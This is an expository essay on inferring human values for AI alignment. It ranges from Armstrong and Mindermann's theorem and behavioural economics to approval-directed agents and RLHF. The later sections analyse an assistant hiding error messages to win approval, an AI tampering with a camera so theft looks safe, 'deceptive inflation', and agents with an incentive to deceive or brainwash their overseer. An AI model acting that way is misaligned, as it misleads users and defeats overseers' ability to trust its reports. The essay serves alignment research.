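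This sounds odd because, for us, the two purposes go together. We predict our friends better when we know what they want and where they tend to slip up. Armstrong argues that we predict other people by running something like our own minds on their situation. We already have the machinery, so using it feels simple. People once found "Thor is angry" a simple explanation of thunder for the same reason, but a programmer would find it much easier to write down the laws of electromagnetism than a working model of an angry god. There is no reason to expect our way of dividing a person into wants and mistakes to be simple for an AI system that doesn't share our machinery.

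Someone could accept this argument about simplicity and still think there is a fact about what a person wants. The theorems show that behaviour doesn't determine that fact, but the same is true of many other facts. The preference stance is therefore a further philosophical step, and the practical problem is the same whether or not one takes it.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

The practical problem is to find a *normative assumption*, which favours one decomposition over another even when both predict the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a contestant at a spelling bee has to spell "normative". The contestant says N, O, A, swears, mutters about being an idiot, turns red and stares at the floor. Treated only as behaviour, the blush is one more output for a decomposition to reproduce. But if we assume that embarrassment usually means a person has failed to get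 what they wanted, we can conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly.

The same assumption would help with the man at dinner. If he groans and says he wishes he had stopped after eating on a full stomach, but never after eating when hungry, we have a reason to pick the second row of the table. Simplicity also becomes useful here, because assuming that most groans mean roughly the same thing is simpler than interpreting each one separately. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't want a machine whose goal is to minimise embarrassment, since it could achieve that by making people shameless. The groans are meant to be evidence of what the man wants, and he may have no preference about groaning itself.

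Assuming that people express regret truthfully does not, by itself, rule out that they are perfectly anti-rational. Armstrong imagines someone who says she is happy when given a sword and unhappy when given a phone. Under this assumption, she prefers the sword. But she could still be anti-rational if she also wants to lie about her preference and fails. To exclude this, we would have to watch her try to get swords on other occasions. An anti-rational planner would then need to be bad at lying but good at getting swords, which makes it more complicated than an ordinary planner. Expressions of regret also aren't always truthful, especially when the person who chose the gift is present.

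In the discussion of a post by Armstrong, one reader thought that a few obvious assumptions of this kind would be enough. Someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen makes a sandwich and doesn't stab himself, which alone seems enough to rule out a reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad candidate is easy to exclude, but thought that many others would take its place, and that excluding them all would amount to writing the right answer by hand. The reader's test also depends on a normative assumption, that people usually avoid what they most want to avoid. Kosoy's score depends on something similar, since a goal gets credit only for how much better than chance the person achieves it.

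*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples are enough, such as "this is a case of anchoring, and anchoring is a bias" or "people often fail to think of options they have never seen". (Anchoring is the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence one's estimate of a price or quantity.) Once a system has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can learn the rest from novels, psychology papers and encyclopaedias. Without that rough idea, it can treat a psychology paper only as more human behaviour to predict.

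Preferences and biases may be too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring has nearly the same formal structure as a taste, and is in some ways more like a taste than like hindsight bias or racial bias. The brain also reuses its parts, as when moral concern about purity draws on disgust. If preferences and biases are this entangled, a system that learned from a few examples might do well on similar cases and badly on unfamiliar ones. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories would be unclear.

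Language models have since learned to distinguish familiar biases from familiar tastes much as people do, which fits the optimistic possibility for ordinary cases. Their success is consistent with the theorem because they learned from text in which people had already made the distinction. It is much less clear how they should classify cases where people disagree.

### Would access to the brain help?

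Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside a person would help a lot. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. She could also be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but either would be a normal one for a person to have.

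Now suppose we can read the procedure she follows. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. The two procedures are easy to tell apart, even though they lead to the same action.

They are easy to tell apart because someone has labelled the quantities. A brain has no such labels, so an observer would have to decide which pattern of activity stands for "my chance of winning". It seems reasonable to pick a signal that rises with good cards and falls with bad ones. That is still an assumption, though a much more modest one than any we would need to infer Alice's wants from her behaviour alone. Armstrong suggests others, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, which would help us tell which parts of a brain hold preferences and which hold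 beliefs. June Ku's requirements for translating brain states into beliefs and preferences serve the same purpose.

Access to the brain should therefore eliminate many decompositions that match behaviour but correspond to nothing in the person's head. It won't determine whether a signal is a reward or a penalty. If some signal in the man's brain rises at the sight of food and drives him to eat, we can call it a reward that he seeks or a penalty that he perversely seeks, and the neurons are the same in both cases. Almost everyone will rightly assume that it is a reward, but that assumption has to come from something other than the neurons.

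Knowing the whole mechanism can also leave a less artificial question open. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then keep pressing another. We could say that it wants to press the first button and the switch works like coercive brain surgery, that it wants to press the second and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation, or that the switch simply changes what it enjoys. A reader objected that such a simple device has no more wants than a retractable pen. That is fair, but the difficulty also arises for a chess program that goes to great lengths to keep its bishops. We can read the formula it uses to calculate the value of each position, but we still can't tell whether the program is meant to value bishops for their own sake or is meant to win and overvalues them.

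For people, the switch might be an advertisement, a drug or a persuasive AI system. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the choice of decomposition determines whether a machine counts such influence as harm. Suppose a man's own choices are worth 10 to him. A machine could reshape him so that he pursues something very easy to get. By his original wants, his new life would be worth 9, and by his new wants it would be worth 100. If the machine gives only a 5% probability to the view that the new wants are what count, it expects

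0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55

from reshaping him, which is more than 10. And if the man makes mistakes, a machine that is certain of his original wants can still gain by taking over his decisions, because it would pursue those wants better than he does. Armstrong and Mindermann note that nothing in the formalism of planners and rewards yet represents a person's mental integrity or self-determination.

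## The case that there are no fixed inner values to recover

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are compatible with the idea that everyone has definite wants that their behaviour fails to reveal. A more radical view is that people often have no definite wants. Christiano also doubts that the question of what a person wants is well defined. The most developed version of this view comes from economics, where experiments have repeatedly found that people's choices depend on how the options are presented.

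In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first, then asked what prices they would sell it for. Both groups were choosing between a mug and money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers, probably because losing a mug feels worse than gaining one feels good. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the wording of the question is a poor reason to value a mug twice as highly. But we still can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

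### Preference purification

Many behavioural economists assume that a person has consistent underlying preferences, and that psychological mechanisms distort them when the person makes a choice. The economist's task is then to work out what the person would have chosen without the distortions. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

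Purification closely resembles the inference of planners and rewards. For example, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments were inconsistent. The economists would fit a model in which the patient misweights probabilities and gives extra weight to losses, then set both biases to zero and let the doctor act on the preferences that remain.

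Infante and colleagues object that this approach pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's faults, but nobody explains how the inner agent gets consistent preferences. They also argue against identifying the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking and the shell with fast, automatic thinking. Reflective thinking, they say, evolved later, apparently to help automatic thinking when it runs into difficulty, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

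The main example is a cafeteria where a man called Joe takes cake or fruit, depending on which is more prominent on the counter. Suppose that Joe instead orders lunch through an AI assistant and picks whichever of the two its menu lists first. He would pay a little extra for that option, so he isn't indifferent between them. The assistant has to list one of them first, so it can't avoid influencing his choice.

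Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would have the assistant find out what Joe would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a correct formula for weighing the two, he could apply it, but neither economics nor decision theory gives any reason to think that one exists. He still feels Joe's pull towards the top item, and without such a formula he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If we insisted that a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and the assistant would learn nothing about Joe from it.

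A preference that reflection seems to uncover may depend on how the person reflected. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from each, so his choices violated his own theory of rational choice. He then asked himself whether he would swap a sure $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had consulted his feelings about a third case and let them decide the other two. Had he approached the problem differently, he might have reversed his first choice instead. If so, June Ku's proposal to look for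 the values a person would reach by their own standards may also yield more than one answer.

Bleichrodt's method would treat someone who made Savage's original choices as misjudging probabilities. But the experimenter has just told that person the probabilities, and they could repeat them if asked. Infante and colleagues conclude that such people behave *as if* they had false beliefs. This describes how the economists' model represents the choices, and the people needn't have made any mistake in reasoning.

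The argument has limits, which Infante and colleagues partly acknowledge. Some households buy energy from the more expensive of two suppliers because the tariffs are confusing. Calling this a mistake is reasonable, since the energy is identical and everyone would rather pay less. The same goes for the woman who salts her coffee, because she would stop as soon as she learned that the jar held salt. Joe's case is different, because telling him that the order of the menu affects his choice might change nothing, or might make him pick the bottom item out of spite.

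In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends preference purification without assuming an inner rational agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purifying Joe's preferences by structural rationality alone doesn't require assuming that he has a perfect reasoner inside him. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't determine which preference to attribute to Joe, because his attitudes would fit together equally well if he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit.

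Infante and colleagues accept a more modest practice that they call *regularisation*. If an economist's model allows each worker only one home, the economist has to pick one address for a worker who has two, but wouldn't claim to have discovered the true one. Similarly, the assistant could put fruit first by convention, as long as nobody described this as satisfying Joe's hidden preference.

### Ranking options only where choices agree

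Economists can also judge what is better for a person without attributing any hidden preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reveal something deeper. They separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but which a helper regards as irrelevant, such as the order of a menu. Their main relation is then

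x P\* y if and only if y is never chosen when x is available,

whatever the conditions and whatever else is on offer. Suppose one person had both valuations of the mug. She would take the mug over $2 and take $8 over the mug in either version of the question, so those rankings stand. At $5 her choice depends on the wording, and P\* leaves the mug and the money unranked. For Joe, P\* doesn't rank cake against fruit. If he never orders rice pudding when either is available, the assistant can safely drop the pudding.

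This relation can never form a cycle, however erratic the person is. If a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a, then a person offered all three at once could not choose any of them, because a rules out b, b rules out c and c rules out a. That is impossible, since she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule of this kind ranks more pairs without sometimes implying that a person's own choice could be improved on.

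This approach often gives the helper no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if we counted choices from every possible situation, conflicts might be so common that choice became almost useless as a guide. So they let economists exclude suspect choices, such as those made by someone confused or manipulated. Infante and colleagues regard this step as close to purification. It does at least require economists to say openly which choices they are ignoring.

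Someone also has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Suppose a person chooses salad for tomorrow but chips when tomorrow comes. One economist may trust the earlier choice because temptation was absent, while another may trust the later one because only then could the person properly appreciate the chips. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this. In Armstrong's terms, they still need a normative assumption, although a smaller one than a full theory of human error. Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer agreed with every position in this earlier work, but he went on to defend behavioural welfare economics against Sugden in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021).

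### Doubts about utility functions in AI alignment

In *The AI is the model*, Charlie Steiner reaches a similar conclusion from Dennett's intentional stance. He argues that the atoms that make up a human being have no one true utility function. We can attribute desires to a person only by describing that person at some level of abstraction, and there is no one true level either. For example, we could describe Joe as wanting cake, something sweet, or a break from work, and each description may help us predict what he does.

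Steiner also doubts that an AI system could extract a person's values as a separate object and pass them to a planner. People care about how events unfold, so a utility function would have to score whole histories of the world. Even if only ten yes-or-no events happened each day, a year would have 2³⁶⁵⁰ possible histories, or more than 10¹⁰⁹⁸. A planner could never use a list that long, so it would have to keep consulting the system's model of the person. The values would then be spread throughout the system. This is an argument against looking for a tidy reward function, but some models of people can still be better than others. Steiner still wants an AI system that can predict which actions would satisfy human values.

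Tan Zhi-Xuan, who also led the work on inferring the goals of short-sighted planners, makes a broader criticism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) rejects what it calls the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying those preferences as far as possible. The approach is widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

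One objection is that preferences leave out the meaning of what people value. A person may refuse to read a friend's diary because it would be a betrayal. A utility function can record that she prefers to leave it shut, but not the idea of betrayal, which she would need to recognise other betrayals. Another objection is that some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also draw on arguments that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and add that expected utility theory doesn't tell us which preferences are morally acceptable.

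One proposal is to align an AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Joe's assistant might then have to list dishes in a fixed order and never promote the most profitable one. It could follow these rules without knowing whether Joe really prefers cake. But the people negotiating the rules would be as sensitive to framing as Joe is, so their agreement might depend on the proposals' wording.

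### Preferences with gaps

Incommensurable values can still be modelled formally. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, drop the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. Companies that train language models usually ask people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the machine will then model that person as imperfectly rational, even if they have made no mistake.

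This misreading can also affect whether a machine defers to people. The paper studies an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is, and can either act or leave the decision to her. Earlier work on this game found that a machine has less reason to defer to someone if it is confident about what she wants and considers her irrational. An assistant that mistook Joe's inability to compare cake and fruit for carelessness might therefore become more willing to order for him.

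A simple way to represent such gaps is to give Joe several utility functions and count one dish as better only if all of them agree:

| | Cake | Fruit | Rice pudding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake at the top of the menu | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Fruit at the top of the menu | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Pudding is last in both rows, but the order of the other two options differs. The assistant should leave the pudding out and let Joe choose between them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule is equivalent to this one whenever a person chooses consistently within each presentation and every menu could appear in every presentation. An assistant can therefore represent Joe accurately without deciding which row contains his true preferences. But it still has to choose a menu order, and it can't use the table to do that.

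### Values as something the brain estimates

People often talk as though they could be wrong about their own values. Someone might say she thought she wanted to be a lawyer, but tried it and didn't like it. John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks seriously in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They propose that the brain holds beliefs about its own values and updates them using feelings of reward as evidence.

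In their example, a diner tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. She enjoys the taste and raises her estimate of how much she values the dish. She then hears that she is eating ant larvae, feels disgust and lowers the estimate. When someone tells her that escamoles are healthy, she raises it again without any new feeling, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, she reflects that she would feel disgust at any insect in her mouth, so this disgust is weak evidence about her values.

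The last step is an ordinary Bayesian inference called *explaining away*. Suppose she initially thinks the dish is as likely to conflict with her values as not. If she would feel disgust with probability 0.8 given a conflict and 0.1 without one, feeling disgusted raises the probability of a conflict to 0.89. But if she also accounts for an inborn aversion that would by itself produce disgust nine times in ten, disgust becomes very likely either way (0.98 with a conflict and 0.91 without), and the probability of a conflict falls to 0.52.

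Under this theory, Joe's assistant can ask how he felt after each lunch, and discount his initial enthusiasm for the top item because the menu order explains it. If he consistently enjoys fruit more, wherever it was on the menu, the assistant has found a stable pattern even though his choices vary. But people's reports of satisfaction also depend on what they are attending to, as Infante and colleagues note, so this evidence may vary with framing too.

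Wentworth and Lorell's sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, asks what these beliefs are about. We can learn facts about Harry Potter although no such boy exists, because the books and films describe him consistently. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values gives a shorter description of her reward signals. This applies Dennett's test for a real pattern to feelings instead of behaviour. They concede that the signals might not compress this way, in which case the sceptic would be entirely right.

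A reader pointed out that rats dislike very salty food until they run short of salt, and then seek it out. We could say that the rats' values changed, or that they valued a stable body chemistry throughout. On Wentworth and Lorell's view, the better description is the one that compresses the signals more. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected to their treatment of drugs, in which they take a sudden rush as a sign that something has interfered with the evidence. Some users say they love the drug. Byrnes argues that whether users see the drug this way depends on whether the idea of themselves pursuing it feels good or bad, and that social pressure can determine this. If so, a person's judgment about which feelings to discount may also be a product of circumstances.

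### Inferring values from other values

Joe has probably never encountered a scorpion in his bedroom, but we can be confident that he doesn't want one there. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, uses cases like this to argue that human values are less of a jumble than they seem. People value many things because they expect them to lead to others, so an observer who knows some of a person's values and beliefs can work out the rest. The value of an outcome o is

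V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value it has for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes, according to the person's beliefs, to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ.

Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and that she thinks a vaccination would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. If the injection has no value to her in itself, vaccination is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10 to her. An ordinary utility function would record the 10 but not the reason for it. An observer who knows the reason can predict that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she were immune, or would welcome a pill that worked as well.

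De Font-Reaulx shares one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' complaints about utility functions, but responds by adding structure to the model. The assistant could use this structure to predict Joe's view of a dish he has never seen. It could also catch some mistakes, for example if Joe orders cake only because he thinks it contains no sugar. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should then serve what Joe wants or what he would want with true beliefs. But SuperReasoner has no false beliefs. The formula would rank his cake and fruit only if his pleasure and his health already had definite weights, and Infante and colleagues deny that they must.

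### Protecting options instead of serving wants

If a helper can't tell what a person wants, it might still protect her ability to get whatever she might later want. Sugden has long defended an economic version of this idea. His *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* argues that opportunity takes priority over welfare. People who know that context affects their choices may still want others to respect those choices.

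Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, turn a similar idea into an objective for a machine. Their machine forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. For every possible goal g, it estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain g if she had it, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can reliably get any one of four dishes has 2 bits of power. The exponent can be any number above 1, and they suggest 2. It makes one dependable option count for more than two uncertain ones.

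The estimates depend on how well the person chooses. Suppose that Joe is Boltzmann-rational, that getting the dish he wants is worth 1, and that any other dish is worth 0. On a menu of k dishes, he gets the one he wants with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). More dishes mean more possible goals, but also more chances to pick wrongly, and his power is greatest at about

k = e^β − 1.

If β is 2, the best menu has about 6 dishes, and Joe gets the one he wants 60% of the time. An assistant that wrongly took β to be 3 would offer him 19 dishes, and he would get the one he wants only 29% of the time. His power would fall from 1.09 bits to 0.69, though the assistant would calculate it as 2.4. (These figures ignore discounting.) So the machine does need a model of the person's limits, as Heitzig and Potham themselves say. It also needs that model to decide when to ask for confirmation. In one of their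 examples, where people give the wrong order 10% of the time, the machine should ask once before obeying.

In inverse reinforcement learning terms, this approach drops the reward function and keeps the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to planners too. If the assistant modelled Joe's lunches as a fixed habit that he would follow whatever he wanted, it would calculate that extra dishes gave him no power. Framing causes a similar difficulty. If Joe arrives wanting fruit but takes cake because it is at the top of the menu, he has been steered away from what he wanted, and the assistant should lay the dishes out side by side or ask whether he is sure. But if he has no goal until he reads the menu, there is nothing for its layout to steer him away from. The assistant has to assume one or the other, because it can't find out which is true by watching him choose.

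Mistakes about what Joe wants do less harm under this approach, since an assistant that keeps both dishes available doesn't have to guess. But every goal on the machine's list counts equally, including goals that nobody has, so whoever writes the list has a large influence on what the machine protects. Heitzig and Potham expect that the machine would usually let people pause it but would often stop them from destroying it. They also warn that it might give people false beliefs about one another when this would help them coordinate. They suggest a compromise in which the machine learns which goals are likely and gives those more weight. Joe's assistant would start by keeping every dish available and gradually tailor the menu to him, but it would then have to infer his goals after all.

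## How inferred values differ from a prediction of approval

Joe's lunch assistant could also predict how he would rate each possible lunch and order the one with the highest predicted rating, without trying to find out what he wants. Ratings, clicks and stated preferences are *approval signals*, observable signs that a person approves. An *approval predictor* is a model trained only to predict such a signal, not to identify the values behind it.

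### The case for predicting approval

Predicting approval avoids the main problems of inferring values. Researchers don't have to separate what Joe wants from the mistakes he makes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is no obstacle. Joe's ratings exist whether or not he has consistent preferences, so Infante and colleagues' doubts don't matter either. Researchers can also test the predictor on ratings they held back, which they can't do for his values because they have no record of them.

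The approach is also in wide use. Developers have trained ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and many other chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes the usual assumption that people choose between the two outputs by the Boltzmann rule, with the reward model's score, G, in place of Q. One can therefore read G as what the person wants, but a developer needn't, since G is useful as long as it predicts the comparisons.

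Christiano proposed in 2014 that approval could replace goals. An *approval-directed agent*, which he calls Arthur, estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A brilliant chess move wouldn't be rated highly if Hugh couldn't see why it was good. Christiano accepts this drawback because he expects such an agent's failures to be milder than those of a goal-directed agent. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would pursue that goal against Hugh's wishes and have a reason to hide the problem from him.

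Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a crossing that ends in collapse 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.999 compared with 0.99, so Arthur takes it.

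Christiano argues in *learn policies or goals* that an approval-directed agent can learn people's goals too. He is replying to the common objection that goals are easier to learn than approval, because people reveal their goals all the time but rate an AI system's actions only occasionally. An agent that had to please an alien, for example, could watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what they value, and help them get it. It would need only enough ratings to confirm that aliens approve of getting what they want. But it would treat the inferred utility function as an approximation, and depart from it whenever it predicted that the aliens would object to the results.

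This is probably the best argument for approval, because it means an approval-directed agent can use any method of inferring values and correct it. The weakness is that people object only to what they notice and understand.

### From an action to a rating

An assistant's action reaches a person's rating in several steps:

action → state of the world → what the person sees → what she believes → approval.

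An approval predictor estimates how much a person will approve, whereas a value model scores the state of the world and uses the person's approval as evidence about which states they want.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system searches through sequences of actions too complicated for a person to follow, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and picks the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. In some of these videos the diamond is safe on its pedestal because the system has stopped a thief. In others the thief has taken it and somebody has tampered with the camera, but people would rate these videos just as highly if they looked the same.

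Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024), in *The Inversion Problem*, find the same gap in more ordinary systems. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to learn preferences, and people often click without thinking. The paper argues that learning preferences requires inferring from behaviour a mental state that the data do not directly record.

Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to fix a program that stops with an error message. The assistant can try to repair the program, which works 70% of the time, or hide the message, which works 95% of the time. Nadia looks at the screen and approves if she sees no message.

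| Action | Chance that she approves | Value if she wants a working program | Value if she wants no error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hide the message | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

An approval predictor ranks hiding the message first. This matches Nadia's ratings, and more data would only confirm it. A value model can instead treat her as someone who wants a working program and believes she has one when the screen is clear. It then attributes her approval to a false belief, just as it would for the man who opened the wrong tin, and gives hiding the message no value.

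But the last column fits her ratings equally well. Someone who simply dislikes error messages would approve of the same screens, so each rating is equally likely under either hypothesis and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Let p be the probability that Nadia wants a working program, and count getting what she wants as worth 1 in either case. Repair is then worth 0.70, whatever p is, and hiding is worth 0.95(1 − p). Repair is the better choice if

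p > 1 − 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.26.

A value model therefore needs only a modest prior belief that people who ask for a repair want one, but that belief must come from a source other than these ratings.

To separate the two hypotheses, we need cases in which Nadia knows that the fault is present without the message, or the message without the fault. For example, the assistant could tell her that it has hidden the message and that the program still crashes. Suppose she would then disapprove with probability 0.9 if she wants a working program, and 0.1 if she only wants the message gone. One disapproving answer multiplies the odds that she wants a working program by 9. A program that works but prints a spurious warning would test the reverse case. If she could have silenced the message herself with one command but spent the evening looking for the bug, her behaviour may already show that she wants a working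 program.

A defender of approval can reply that we should train the predictor on these informed ratings. The predictor would then also rank repair first, without any theory of Nadia. This is close to what Christiano had in mind, since Hugh is supposed to consider each action at length. The remaining disagreement is about cases where nobody can tell Nadia what really happened.

The timing of the approval also matters. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes takes up a distinction drawn by the AI researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise Hugh's future approval has a reason to deceive or even brainwash him. Evaluating plans by Hugh's present approval removes that reason, because Hugh as he is now would normally disapprove of a plan to brainwash him. Byrnes compares this to pride. If Alex admires Hugh for valuing honesty, Alex won't want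 to trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, because he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan.

Under this rule, the assistant would reject a plan to hide Nadia's error message, as a value model would. But Byrnes has no solution to two difficulties that Demski raised. First, an agent may consider billions of plans, which is too many for Hugh to judge himself, so a learned imitation of him has to judge them, and it may judge them differently. Second, if a plan depends on physics that Hugh has never heard of, his present opinion of it is of little use.

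Some recent training methods use approval of this kind, including MONA, which David Lindner described on the podcast AXRP (2025). The agent receives its reward one step at a time, so it has no incentive to set up a trick that earns reward later. Part of each reward reflects how much sense the step makes to people who are thinking ahead. Good long-term plans can still earn a reward, but only if people understand them.

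### When the person sees only part of the situation

Lang and colleagues have worked out what ordinary RLHF does when people rate what they see. In their main example, an assistant installs graphics software and can send any error messages to a place where the user won't look. The user sees observations o instead of the true sequence of events s, and forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened. Her ratings then follow the value that she expects,

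G_obs = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where G(s) is what the events are really worth to her and the sum runs over everything that might have happened. If the same events always produce the same observations, RLHF with unlimited data trains the assistant to maximise G_obs instead of G.

Suppose a working program is worth 1 to Nadia and a visible crash is worth 0. A hidden crash is worth −1, because she will rely on a broken program. If she assigns probability h to a hidden crash whenever the screen is clear, a clear screen looks worth 1 − 2h to her. At h = 0.1 that is 0.8, so on average hiding looks worth 0.76 and repair looks worth 0.56. The true value of hiding is −0.95, and that of repair is 0.70.

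Making Nadia more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. At h = 0.6, a clear screen looks worse to her than a visible crash, so an assistant trained on her ratings would leave the message on the screen. Even a successful repair would lower its score unless the assistant proved that the repair was real, and the proof might take more effort than it was worth.

Lang and colleagues define both kinds of failure by comparing an assistant with the best possible one. A person's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and her underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero if there is no such excess. An assistant shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better on average than the best possible assistant and causes more overestimation. It shows *overjustification* if it causes less underestimation but actually performs worse. They compare overjustification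 to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't get the best ratings, then the chosen policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is short. For any policy,

average G_obs − average G = average overestimation − average underestimation.

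The chosen policy looks better than the optimal one but is actually worse, so overestimation minus underestimation is greater for the chosen policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

We could try to correct for this by including the user's beliefs in the model. But even if we know those beliefs exactly, her ratings may not determine her values. A clear log after a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so we can use her ratings to infer only the average value she places on the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that errors were suppressed, and she rates the clear log at 1. She may value both cases at 1, or she may value the honest installation at 0 and the one with suppression at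 10, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. An assistant that inferred the second set of values would suppress errors.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated users in four small settings. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and a version that was given the users' beliefs chose the right one in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting didn't determine which policy was right. So modelling beliefs helps, though these are toy problems in which the researchers wrote the beliefs themselves.

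People don't form beliefs about complete sequences of events, however, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of a few features that a person cares about. To get her rating, they multiply how strongly she believes each feature is present by how much she likes it, then add up the results. They apply this to an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball. If we know that the viewers believed it was grasping the ball, we can attribute their approval to grasping and train the robot to do that.

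In another of their examples, an evaluator rates blocks of computer code for several features, including whether they are valid and whether they have a security flaw. He misses the flaw in one valid block. If he never notices a flaw in any other block, his ratings contain no information about how he feels about flaws, and a value function that rewards flaws fits the ratings perfectly. A second valid block can show how he feels if he notices its flaw. If he rates the first block 4 and the second −1, the difference of −5 is how much he minds a flaw. A model that ignored his beliefs would treat the two blocks as having the same features and could not explain the different ratings.

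His mistaken rating does no harm here because the model includes the mistake. But we need a way to get that model. Lang and Forré note that we could always use a single feature called "goodness", which would fit any ratings but require us to know the person's values already. They suggest taking a much richer set of features from the internal representations of large AI models, in the hope that a person's own concepts are simple combinations of them. They have not yet tested this experimentally.

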